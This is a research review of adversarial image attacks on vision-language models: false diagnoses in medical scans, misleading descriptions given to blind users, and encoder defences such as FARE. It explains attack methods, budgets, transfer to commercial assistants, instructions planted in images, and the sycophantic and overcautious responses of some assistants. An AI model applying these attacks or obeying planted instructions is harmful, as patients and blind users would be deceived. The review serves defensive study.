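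The attack can make the model invent or erase disease in individual pictures, as Loughzali and colleagues say, but the attacker can't choose which of the two happens. At 8/255 the model reported disease in 14 of the 17 retinas and called 14 of the 16 skin lesions benign, regardless of what they showed. It also identified both a chest X-ray and a retina as the abdomen and mentioned the liver. The model seems to give a habitual answer when it can no longer interpret the picture, although the retinal results at 4/255 fit that explanation less well. Even without an attack, it answered "no" to the pneumonia question for all 20 chest X-rays, ten of which showed pneumonia, so the researchers had to drop that question.

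Training on medical images did not protect the MedITok encoder from attack. Loughzali and colleagues compared it with UniTok, which has the same design but learned from general images. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output and measured how often it ranked a diseased image above a healthy one, where 50% is guessing. Under attack at 2/255, this rate fell from 92% to 24% with MedITok and from 91% to 72% with UniTok. The two encoders may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that medical training made MedITok weaker.

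The researchers did not report showing the altered pictures to clinicians. Their limits on how much an image could change are also slightly unclear. They write that the limits apply to values scaled from −1 to 1, which would make each limit half as large on the usual pixel scale, but they label some tables as using the usual scale. Their warning that compression or transmission could cause the same failures without an attacker has little support, since random noise of the same strength did almost no harm.

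### Plausible wrong reports

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried to make models produce errors that a doctor might believe, rather than obvious ones such as placing a retina next to the liver. The attacker doesn't have the models' weights. They used 1,000 X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and skin images.

MedFocusLeak starts with the true findings, and GPT-4 makes them false by changing a few words, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The attacker writes the false text on a blank picture, which becomes the target after further optimisation. Another program marks the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, and the attacker alters only the ten largest square patches outside it. As in M-Attack, the optimisation matches random crops of the scan to the target, using four open CLIP models. An extra term in the optimisation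 draws the model's attention away from the diseased area and towards the altered background. Within the patches, each pixel value can change by at most 16/255 of its full range.

In the published examples, the attack changed the reported finding from a possible mole-like growth to a malignant melanoma, and from a suspected brain tumour to a normal brain scan. It is harder to tell how often this happens. GPT-4 compared each model's answers before and after the attack and rated the change from 0 to 1. A high rating meant that a diagnostic detail had changed in an otherwise consistent report, while a rating near 0 meant that the new report described a different kind of scan. The average ratings were 0.79 for InternVL, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. GPT-5 averaged between 0.45 and 0.51, depending on the type of scan.

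These averages measure how much the model's answers changed, not how often the attack succeeded. The researchers told the judge to give a rating of 0.4 to 0.6 for changes that were minor, ambiguous or possibly just a rewording. The judge also did not check whether the model reported the particular falsehood the attacker had written. Models word their reports differently from one run to the next, so a useful comparison would be the rating for two answers about the same unaltered scan.

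Older attacks, including the one Dong and colleagues used on Bard, scored 0.37 to 0.40 on GPT-5, so the new method's advantage there is moderate. Ghosh and colleagues write that their combined score for success and image quality, 0.408, nearly doubles the best earlier result of 0.225, but their table lists an earlier method at 0.33.

They also suggest that reasoning models resist better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and the medical model MedVLM-R1 had low ratings. But those models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning, and extended reasoning made almost no difference to M-Attack's success on Claude 3.7.

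In this study, three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 altered cases for each type of scan and each attack method. On a scale where 5 means indistinguishable from the original and 3 means noticeable but still readable, MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5. The raters evidently saw many of the changes, which Ghosh and colleagues call imperceptible. The interns rated the false text's potential to mislead at 3.94 out of 5. With a budget of 4/255 instead, GPT-4's average rating on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.74 to 0.43.

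### MedGemma and the commercial assistants

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used 18 images of cancers confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. Their attacks on MedGemma, Google's medical model, succeeded more than 80% of the time when they had full access to it. When they computed the altered images on other open models instead, the attacks succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5, 37% on MedGemma, 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

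Claude also resisted better than its rivals in the earlier tests on everyday photographs. However, the study is a conference abstract that doesn't state how much each pixel could be changed or what counted as success, and it reports no check by clinicians. It included 18 cancers, which is too few for the percentages to be precise.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports a much smaller effect on the same model, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. A projected gradient descent attack lowered MedGemma's accuracy on questions about eight types of medical image from 68.75% to 54.38%. General models that the researchers had fine-tuned on medical questions in the standard way fell to about 25%. The two results for MedGemma may differ because of the strength of the attack, the images or the definition of success, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often an attacker would succeed.

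A model may show no doubt when it misdiagnoses an altered scan. In an example from *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to choose one of four labels for a chest X-ray. It labeled the original "lung opacity" and the altered version "COVID-19", with high confidence both times. COVID-19 can cause lung opacities, so the false finding is fairly close to the true one. The study counted any wrong diagnosis as a successful attack.

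The main results side by side:

| Study | Model | Images | Budget | False finding sought | Result | Clinicians' check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughzali and colleagues | LLaVA-Med with MedITok | Retinal photographs | 8/255 | None in particular | 10 of 17 correct diagnoses reversed | None reported |
| Loughzali and colleagues | LLaVA-Med with MedITok | Skin images | 8/255 | None in particular | 8 of 16 correct diagnoses reversed | None reported |
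| Ghosh and colleagues | GPT-5 | Six types of scan | 16/255, background only | A plausible change to the true findings | Average rating of 0.45 to 0.51 out of 1 | Image quality 3.5 out of 5 |
| Shiroshima and Takemoto | MedGemma, full access | 18 cancers | Not stated | Not stated | Over 80% | None reported |
| Shiroshima and Takemoto | GPT-5, transfer | 18 cancers | Not stated | Not stated | 44% | None reported |

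In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) instead hid text instructions in cancer images. This works because the model reads and follows them, whereas altered pixels change how the tissue appears to the model.

A model's resistance to altered images is a poor guide to its resistance to planted instructions. Shiroshima and Takemoto tested both, and few altered images fooled Claude 4.1 Opus, but planted instructions succeeded on it 69% of the time, the highest rate of the four models. MedFocusLeak may fall between the two methods, because its target is a picture of written words and faint traces of writing could end up in the background.

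### Questions that do not fit the scan

A model might protect its user by objecting when a question and a scan don't match. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical MLLM is Vulnerable*, found little sign of this. They asked four medical models about images while naming the wrong type of scan or the wrong part of the body, for instance by calling a chest X-ray a brain MRI. The refusal rates were almost the same as for correctly worded questions:

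| Model | Correct description | Wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| RadFM | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| XrayGLM | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| CheXagent | 0.6% | 1.1% |

None of these images had altered pixels. Huang and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, so the table shows how rarely the models declined to answer, not how often their answers were false. Still, a clinician who opens the wrong file can't rely on the model to flag the mistake.

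The rest of the study is about jailbreaks, which have less to do with false findings. An attack counts as successful if the answer to a harmful request contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The optimised attack alters the image and adds nonsense text to the question. The nominal limit on changes to the image was 0.3, or about 77/255, but ten steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 20/255.

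Huang and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose text and image get a low similarity score from an encoder such as CLIP. This could catch a question accidentally paired with the wrong image, but it is less promising against an altered scan because feature matching manipulates similarity under such encoders.

### The route from scanner to clinician

Whether an attack is practical depends on where the attacker can access the image. A hospital scanner usually saves images in DICOM, a standard medical format, and sends them to a central archive. Other software later retrieves an image, converts it to a format the model accepts and sends it to the model. A clinician then reads the model's answer, perhaps with the original scan open on another screen.

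Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who sticks a patterned patch on the camera lens so that the software classifies every retina as diseased. The patch is visible in the photograph, so a person who looked at it would probably notice. An attacker who controlled the scanner's software could add a subtler pattern. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes one fixed pattern that works on many tissue images, so the attacker would not need to compute a new one for each patient. It lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CONCH, a medical counterpart of CLIP, from 95.6% to 78.9%.

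Someone with permission to write to the archive could replace a stored scan. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that imaging devices immediately compute a hash of every picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. Anyone could later recompute the hash and compare the two to detect tampering in the archive. The comparison would not reveal a patch on the lens or a pattern added before the device computes the hash. Finlayson and colleagues also warned in 2018 that American hospitals had no shared way to verify that a record was intact, and that hospital software is updated so slowly that weaknesses may persist for years.

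An attacker with this much access has stronger tools. Loughzali and colleagues mention CT-GAN, a 2019 method that uses a generative model to add or remove visible signs of disease in a three-dimensional scan. Such changes could deceive the radiologist as well as the software.

Scans are probably easiest to tamper with on the way to the model, because pixels altered after the conversion reach it almost unchanged. The hospital can't check the converted picture against a hash of the archived scan, since the two don't match even when nobody has tampered with the picture. It would have to convert the archived original again and compare the results. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest sending raw images straight to an independent third party, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer handles them before the analysis. No such check exists when a patient uploads a picture of a scan to a commercial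 assistant. People upload pictures of medicine packets in much the same way, and assistants have given false advice about them.

Some systems also search a database for similar past cases and give them to the model as background. *Medusa* (2025) describes an attack on this search. In a test where LLaVA-Med wrote pneumonia reports and pixel changes were limited to 8/255, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with one search model and 66% with another, compared with 2% and 27% for an earlier method. A clinician who checked the evidence behind such a report might find past cases that appear to support it.

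If the change is imperceptible, a radiologist who reads the scan still sees what is there and can overrule the model. The attack is therefore most dangerous where nobody qualified looks at the image, as in an automated insurance check, a patient's own question to an assistant, or automated screening. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first image-reading algorithm that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

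A clinician who checks the scan may still be influenced by a confident report, especially on a borderline case. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) included human readers in a test of adversarial medical images. An equivalent test for vision-language models would give doctors the altered scan and the model's false report, then record their diagnoses. The interns in Ghosh and colleagues' study rated images and texts but did not diagnose patients.

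### Exported pictures and original files

The experiments on vision-language models do not show that the attacks would work on original scan files. Loughzali and colleagues used 256 by 256 pixel images, and Ghosh and colleagues assumed a single frame already converted to the format the model expects. This may matter little for retinal and skin photographs, which are usually ordinary colour images from the start. It may matter more for CT scans, which typically store thousands of brightness levels instead of 256. Software selects a range of these levels, called a window, to display.

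Suppose an attacker alters a CT picture by 8/255 in a window 400 units wide, a common choice for soft tissue. Each of the 255 steps covers about 1.6 units, so the change amounts to about 12.5 units in the original file. If the hospital's software then prepares the scan with a window 1,500 units wide, as is usual for lungs, those 12.5 units become only about two steps. A change of 1/255 in the first window would shrink to about a quarter of a step, and rounding would remove most of it. Resizing weakens the attack further. A CT scan also has many slices, so the attacker must know which ones the model will receive.

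An attack on original files may still be possible. An attacker who knows the hospital's conversion software could include it in the optimisation, and the files' finer brightness levels would allow more precise changes. But a success rate measured on exported pictures can't be assumed to hold for original files.

### Has it happened to a patient?

None of these studies documents a clinical incident. Finlayson and colleagues described hypothetical scenarios, and the later researchers ran experiments on existing image collections. None of them looked for real cases, so the lack of any in their papers is weak evidence that none has occurred. An imperceptible change would be hard to recognise afterwards unless the hospital had kept a trustworthy copy of the original scan, and a doctor who noticed the wrong report would probably assume it was an ordinary model error.

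## What is the risk to blind and low-vision users?

A sighted user can compare a false description with the picture, but a blind user usually can't. The risk is greatest with images that other people post, such as product pictures and photographs on social media. It is much smaller with photographs that users take themselves, because a stranger has little chance to alter them.

No published study seems to have tested adversarial images with blind or low-vision participants. Researchers have tested such images on models and have separately studied how blind people deal with ordinary mistakes in AI descriptions. Any claim about how blind users would respond to an attack is inferred from these two kinds of evidence.

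### What people use AI descriptions for

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads what is on the screen aloud. For an image, it reads the alternative text (alt text), a description that the person posting the image can add but often doesn't. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes how Facebook tried to supply missing descriptions with a system that identified faces, objects and themes in photographs. Facebook tested the system for two weeks with about 9,000 users of VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader.

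Newer services also answer questions. Be My Eyes began connecting blind people with sighted volunteers in 2015, and in 2023 it introduced an assistant based on GPT-4 (*Announcing 'Be My AI'*). It says more than half a million blind people use its app. Microsoft's Seeing AI offers similar features, and some people give their pictures directly to ChatGPT or Gemini.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines what people ask such services. The researchers built an app called VisionPal on GPT-4o, gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each in late 2024, and collected 551 diary entries. The most common goals were identifying something (21%) and reading text, numbers or graphics (14%). About two-thirds of the entries came from participants' homes. Participants checked medicines, dosages and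 allergens, asked whether food was cooked, and looked for boxes while moving house.

VisionPal's one-sentence opening descriptions were usually right, and 92% contained nothing invented. Its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, it answered 57% correctly and in full, and gave false information in reply to 22%. That figure rose to 35% for questions about text and graphics. These errors could be hard to notice, such as a dosage of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

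Be My Eyes tells users in *Using Be My AI* not to use its assistant for medicines, dosages or other safety matters. The diary study suggests that people will ask an assistant such questions anyway, although participants were told not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. None of these mistakes involved an attacker, and for medicines and labels at home, researchers have measured only the danger from ordinary error.

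### How users respond to wrong descriptions

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind people read a Twitter account the researchers had made. It held 14 real tweets with images, captioned by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong, and many captions included a statement of the software's confidence.

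The participants still believed many of the wrong captions. One tweet linked to a *New York Times* article about Italy's treatment of gay people, with a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's David. The software captioned the picture as a person holding a tennis racquet, with a note that it was not really confident. One participant guessed the tweet was about a gay tennis player. Another wondered what a tennis racquet had to do with the story and wanted to read the article to find out.

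People also did not check captions the way they said they did. One woman said she trusted the captions only half the time and always asked her daughter before sharing a picture. But she said she would probably have shared a photograph of Hillary Clinton on stage, believing it showed a skateboarder. When the researchers told her what it was, she imagined her friends demanding to know why she was posting about politics.

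MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users, who rated captions on ten tweets. Some heard how likely each caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others heard how likely it was to be wrong. Expressing the likelihood as a number rather than in words made no significant difference.

When a caption clashed with its tweet, people who heard the chance of error trusted the caption less (1.8 versus 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 versus 3.8 out of 5). The effects were small, and the researchers partly inferred belief from ratings of usefulness. When a caption suited its tweet, the warning made no difference to trust, and people who heard it found the caption slightly more helpful.

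An attacker can choose a false description that suits the post. In the experiment, two of the four captions that suited their tweets were wrong. One described two otters as a bear, and the other described basil leaves as broccoli. The model could also assign high confidence to its false description of an altered image, so a warning based on that confidence might never appear. The wording that helped in this experiment would therefore probably do little against a careful attack.

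These captions came from much weaker software than today's assistants, but newer studies also find that mistakes are hard to catch. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind people descriptions of nine difficult pictures and asked them to point out anything unreliable. They got one description for some pictures and nine for others, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The nine were either listed or merged into a summary of what the models agreed and disagreed on.

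| | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims rightly identified, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Sound claims wrongly reported, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions also contain more mistakes than one, so the gain in the first two rows partly reflects the extra material. With a single description, participants mostly judged reliability by how detailed it was and whether it used words like "perhaps". One person thought a description of a chart was very reliable because it sounded factual, although it was among the descriptions with the most errors. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, unlike someone scrolling through messages.

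Touch may help too. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) discusses ImageExplorer, a system that lets users explore a picture by touch in several layers. It made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. It might also expose an attack that leaves part of the original scene in place, but this is untested.

People may check descriptions less as the services improve. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found lower trust in an earlier study of older captioning software, and one VisionPal user gradually stopped checking its answers as they kept proving correct. If attacks are rare, most users will have learned to trust the service from months of accurate descriptions before they encounter an attack.

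### Who controls the pixels

An attacker has to alter the image before the model receives it. When a user photographs a tin in their kitchen, the picture goes from their phone to the service and then to the model, so an attacker would have to break into the phone or the service to change it. But whoever posts a picture on a website could have altered it first.

Be My AI accepts both users' own photographs and images from other people. On a phone, users can hold a finger on a picture in a web browser or on Facebook and send it to the assistant. They can also send pictures from their gallery, which holds images they have received as well as photographs they have taken.

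| Task | Who controls the pixels | Possible checks besides the image |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a food label or medicine box at home | The user | Barcode, touch, smell |
| Choosing clothes or checking whether food is cooked | The user | Touch, smell, a thermometer |
| Reading a sign, poster or display | The user, though someone else controls the scene | A passer-by, knowledge of the place |
| Comparing products in an online shop | The seller or the shop | Reviews, a different shop |
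| Understanding a photograph on social media | The person who posted it | Replies, other reports of the event |
| Reading a chart or document that arrives as an image | The sender | The original file, a call to the sender |

Schlarmann and Hein's attack removed most of OpenFlamingo's accuracy on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, but an outsider would find those photographs the hardest to access. The tests on product pictures and news images are closer to a realistic attack on a blind user, though nobody designed them with blind users in mind.

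The diary study can't show how often people ask about images that others control, because VisionPal was built around taking a photograph. Only about 2% of the recorded goals involved describing digital content. When Chen, Iyer and Pavel let participants choose 18 pictures to try, five concerned shopping, and others showed a stock price and the path of a tornado. People often come across these subjects in images that someone else made.

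Users still face some risk when they take the photograph themselves. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studies attacks on AI smart glasses in which the attacker places instructions for the model in the scene itself, so even an unaltered photograph can contain them. These attacks differ from invisible pixel changes, which would have to survive being printed and then photographed.

An attacker may not need an adversarial image to deceive a blind user who is alone. A seller could post a picture of a better product or write false alt text, and the user couldn't see the deception. Zini and colleagues warn that people may trust false descriptions because adversarial changes are hard to see, but a blind person can't see a large change either. The attack on medicine packaging needed a budget of 32/255, which is less of an obstacle when no sighted person is there to notice the change.

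An imperceptible change to a picture is useful to an attacker when sighted people will see the picture too. A watch seller could show sighted customers the watch they will receive while the assistant tells blind customers that it is from a luxury brand. A moderator who looked at the listing would find nothing wrong. Blind users who complained might have trouble convincing anyone, because the picture would match the product and the assistant might describe it correctly after an update.

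### Asking again, asking another model, asking a person

Blind people already check AI descriptions. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 regular users of visual assistance apps. These users tried the apps on familiar objects to learn the apps' weaknesses, checked descriptions with their other senses, compared several apps, and chose carefully when to involve a sighted person.

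The six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described similar habits. One scanned a can's barcode first and then checked whether the AI's description agreed. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer if it came back as "bottle" three times. These are good checks on ordinary mistakes because each adds new information. They mostly fail for a picture on a website, which has no barcode to scan and shows only the angle the seller chose.

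Asking the model again adds no new information about the picture. When one interviewee asked, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", the assistant corrected its answer to maroon. Such a question can fix a careless answer, but not one caused by misleading image features. A changed answer also doesn't prove the first one was wrong, because models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them.

Some interviewees also blamed themselves for wrong answers, thinking the lighting or camera angle was at fault. If an attack only partly succeeds and produces a vague or confused answer, users might therefore blame the photograph. They would have less reason to do so with a clear picture supplied by a shop.

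A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. When Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreement among them, which accounted for at least 94% of the claims they reported. Agreement reassured them, and one woman said she felt "pretty secure" about anything on which all the models agreed. If an altered image misleads every model in the same way, comparing their descriptions will make the falsehood more believable.

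A second app may repeat the first app's false description for two reasons. The apps may run the same model, or models from the same company. Be My Eyes sends pictures to OpenAI, so asking ChatGPT about the same picture may not provide a useful second opinion. Two different models may also share a weakness. *AnyAttack* (Zhang et al.) reports that its images transferred to four commercial models.

M-Attack's success rates at 16/255 were 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of second model matters. If all three received the same 100 pictures, at least 73 fooled both GPT-4o and Gemini, so a user who asked both would usually have heard two similar false descriptions. At least 66 fooled GPT-4o but not Claude, so a user who asked those two would usually have had a chance to notice a conflict. These are old versions and the study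 counted success generously, so the rates can't be used to decide which assistants to pair today.

Even a conflict between models' descriptions doesn't show which one is right. In Chen, Iyer and Pavel's study, one participant called a correct detail on a map unreliable because only some of the models had mentioned it.

A sighted person is the best check on an adversarial image, because the image still looks like the original to them. A friend shown an altered photo of an ordinary watch would see an ordinary watch and say so. This works only if the friend looks at the picture instead of judging whether the description sounds plausible. The friend also could not detect a simpler deception, in which the seller posts a photo of a different product.

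Asking a sighted person to check a description is not always convenient. Be My AI users can call a volunteer from within a chat, but these calls use live video, which works better for a physical object, such as a can of food, than for a picture on the phone's own screen. Users may not want a stranger to see a bank letter or a medical result. A fluent and plausible description also gives them little reason to suspect a problem and ask for help.

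### Why users want imperfect descriptions

A service could reduce the risk by refusing uncertain or sensitive questions, but many users object. MacLeod and colleagues asked a man who had just learned how wrong the captions could be whether he would prefer less information that was more reliable. He still wanted more information and said, "I can make that decision whether I want to trust it or not." The woman who would have shared the Clinton photograph, however, preferred less detailed captions that she could rely on.

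Participants in the diary study also complained about refusals. VisionPal read out one man's letter about his salary in full but would not read similar mail for another participant. One woman wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" when the app could not determine something about a person's appearance. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that refusals can keep blind people from information they would struggle to obtain privately, because the alternative is to show it to a sighted person.

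The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) collected opinions of Be My AI from 76 users, and all but one said something positive. One user called it "another layer of dignity" because it let blind people do things that normally require sighted help. People who had given up on the service may have been less likely to comment, but the replies show what its users would lose if it stopped answering.

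Users also vary their trust according to what is at stake. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees double-checks medicines but doesn't care whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi. This rule is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but to apply it to attacks, users would also have to consider who made the picture and what that person might gain. Current services give them little help with this, since they describe a stranger's product photograph in the same voice as the user's own kitchen.

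## Which defences keep a model's descriptions true?

The best-tested defence is to retrain the vision encoder so that small pixel changes affect its features less. This can stop an attacker from making a model output a chosen sentence, but the model still describes altered pictures less accurately than clean ones. Other defences try to detect altered pictures, clean them before the model receives them, or limit the harm from false answers.

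### Training the encoder on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack a network while they train it. For each training picture, they use projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for the most harmful change within a budget, then adjust the network's weights to reduce the harm. Written as a formula, they look for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max L( f_θ(x′), y ), over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

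where *y* is the correct output and *L* is the loss on it.

Mao and colleagues applied this to CLIP in a 2023 method called TeCoA, which uses labelled photographs from ImageNet. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, CLIP's text encoder *g* computes the features of a phrase *t*ₖ, such as "a photo of a goldfish". TeCoA then trains the image encoder *f* to match an attacked picture with the phrase for its correct category *y*:

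sₖ = cos( f(x′), g(tₖ) )

L_TeCoA = − log( exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) )

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this method. Training towards a fixed list of labels can distort the features of anything not on the list. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a feature vector, so that length can drift during training, even though LLaVA's language model depends on it.

Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It compares the new encoder's features for an attacked picture with the features that the original encoder, *f*₀, gave the clean picture:

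L_FARE(f, x) = max ‖ f(x′) − f₀(x) ‖₂², over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

In the invented two-number encoder from the discussion of feature matching, a photograph of a bird had features (4, 1), and an attacker moved them to (1.5, 5), close to those of a bus. The squared distance is 2.5² + 4² = 22.25, and FARE adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce it. If the attacker can move the features no further than (3.4, 2.2) after training, the squared distance is only 1.8. The language model may then describe the bird badly, but it is unlikely to mention a bus.

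The unaltered picture is also within the budget, so the loss keeps its features close to the original ones too. Developers can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that small shifts in the features have a limited effect on how well a picture matches any text *t*:

| cos(f(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t)) | ≤ 2 ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / max( ‖f(x)‖, ‖f₀(x)‖ )

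For example, if the features move by 5% of their length, the similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1. The training used ten PGD steps per picture and two passes through ImageNet, and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

### How much of the description survives

The researchers ran an untargeted attack on LLaVA-1.5 using photographs from COCO and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions. The attacker always had full access to the defended model. The budget after each method's name is the one used in training.

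| Vision encoder | Unaltered | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

With ordinary CLIP, the captions under attack were about as bad as human captions paired with the wrong photographs, which scored 3.01 in the 2023 study of OpenFlamingo. FARE trained at 4/255 did much better, but the attack still cut its score by 60%, from 102.4 to 40.9. It also scored 13 points lower than ordinary CLIP on unaltered pictures. FARE's advantage over TeCoA was less consistent on questions about pictures. In one collection, TeCoA trained at 4/255 answered 31.7% correctly under attack and FARE 30.5%.

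In a separate test, the attacker tried to make a model output each of six chosen sentences, including the one about vaccination, using 25 photographs per sentence. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and succeeded if the output contained the exact sentence.

| Vision encoder | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% |
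| TeCoA, 4/255 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

From these results, Schlarmann and colleagues conclude in their abstract that stealth attacks by third parties "are no longer possible" with the new encoder. This claim is too strong even for the sizes of image change they tested, because no successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Later researchers also broke the same encoder with larger changes.

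FARE also protected against images computed on undefended models. The researchers made images to attack OpenFlamingo, which used ordinary CLIP, and then showed them to LLaVA with FARE. LLaVA's captions scored 108.8, as good as on clean pictures. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead compute the images on the researchers' robust encoder, which they have released.

### Why a chosen sentence is easier to stop

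An attacker who wants the model to output a specific sentence has to get every word right, so a defence counts as successful if it changes a single word, even when the output is still wrong. Keeping the description accurate requires ruling out every wrong caption the attacker can reach, and some of those need only a small shift in the image features.

In one published example, the attacker wanted LLaVA to caption a photograph of a yellow train with advice to sell stocks. With the TeCoA defence, LLaVA wrote "A yellow bus is parked at a gas station." The study counts this as a failed attack, although LLaVA described the train as a bus. If the attacker had wanted a bus, the same caption would have counted as a success. With FARE, LLaVA correctly described a yellow train on the tracks.

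Most of the six target sentences are unrelated to the photographs, although the one about vaccination is fairly close to the picture of the hospital bed. The test therefore gives little information about attacks whose false description is close to the true one. Making a model describe a cheap watch as a Rolex probably requires a smaller shift in the features than making it respond to a photograph of a train with financial advice, so an encoder that always prevents the second may still allow the first.

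### Mistakes on ordinary pictures

The robust encoders FARE and TeCoA made LLaVA hallucinate more on unaltered pictures. On POPE, a yes-or-no test of which objects are present, LLaVA scored 84.5% with ordinary CLIP, 76.3% with FARE trained at 4/255 and 72.2% with TeCoA. If attacks and ordinary hallucinations had the same cause, a robust encoder should reduce both. But these encoders had probably lost some of the detail that the language model needs, so the result doesn't settle whether the two kinds of error share a cause.

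Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, found another drawback. They degraded COCO photographs at five levels and measured how far the caption score fell from the mildest to the most severe. In simulated fog, it fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP and 84% with FARE. When they reduced contrast, it fell by 31% with CLIP and 94% with FARE. Such a defence could do more harm than good for people who photograph their own surroundings in poor conditions, as many blind users do, because strangers can rarely alter those photographs.

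### Larger robust encoders

FARE's brief training was meant to preserve what CLIP had already learned. Two studies from 2025 used far more adversarial training. Malik and colleagues took image encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on web-scale datasets, then trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with them. The largest encoder has about a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for LLaVA's CLIP encoder.

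Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model adversarially from scratch. Training on about 5.8 billion picture samples took around a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then attacked the pictures again while teaching the complete LLaVA model to answer questions, so it learned to predict the right next word despite the changes. When they tried this second stage with ordinary CLIP, training failed completely.

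The COCO caption scores under untargeted attack were:

| Study | Defence | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | None | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Malik and colleagues | FARE, 4/255 | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Malik and colleagues | Largest robust encoder | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | FARE, 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
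| Wang and colleagues | New encoder only | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | New encoder and second stage, 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

The two studies used different random photographs, and FARE's scores differ widely between them, so scores are only comparable within each study. Both new defences roughly doubled FARE's score at 4/255. Their encoders are larger than FARE's, which may account for part of the gain.

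Wang and colleagues' defence lost less accuracy on ordinary pictures. With their new encoder alone, LLaVA scored 84.8% on POPE, compared with 85.9% for ordinary CLIP, and answered 45.1% of questions about text in pictures correctly, compared with 46.1%. The second stage lowered the text score to 38.9%. Malik and colleagues' model scored only 24.3% on such questions, compared with 44.1% for ordinary CLIP in their test. Losing the ability to read text is serious for a defence, because legible text is one of the main obstacles to attacks on medicine boxes and news screenshots.

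Malik and colleagues tried to recover the lost detail by giving the model an ordinary encoder as well as the robust one. This raised the caption score on unaltered pictures from 110.4 to 125.9. But under a somewhat weaker attack at 4/255, the combined model scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. The attacker only needs to corrupt the ordinary encoder's features, because the language model uses both sets.

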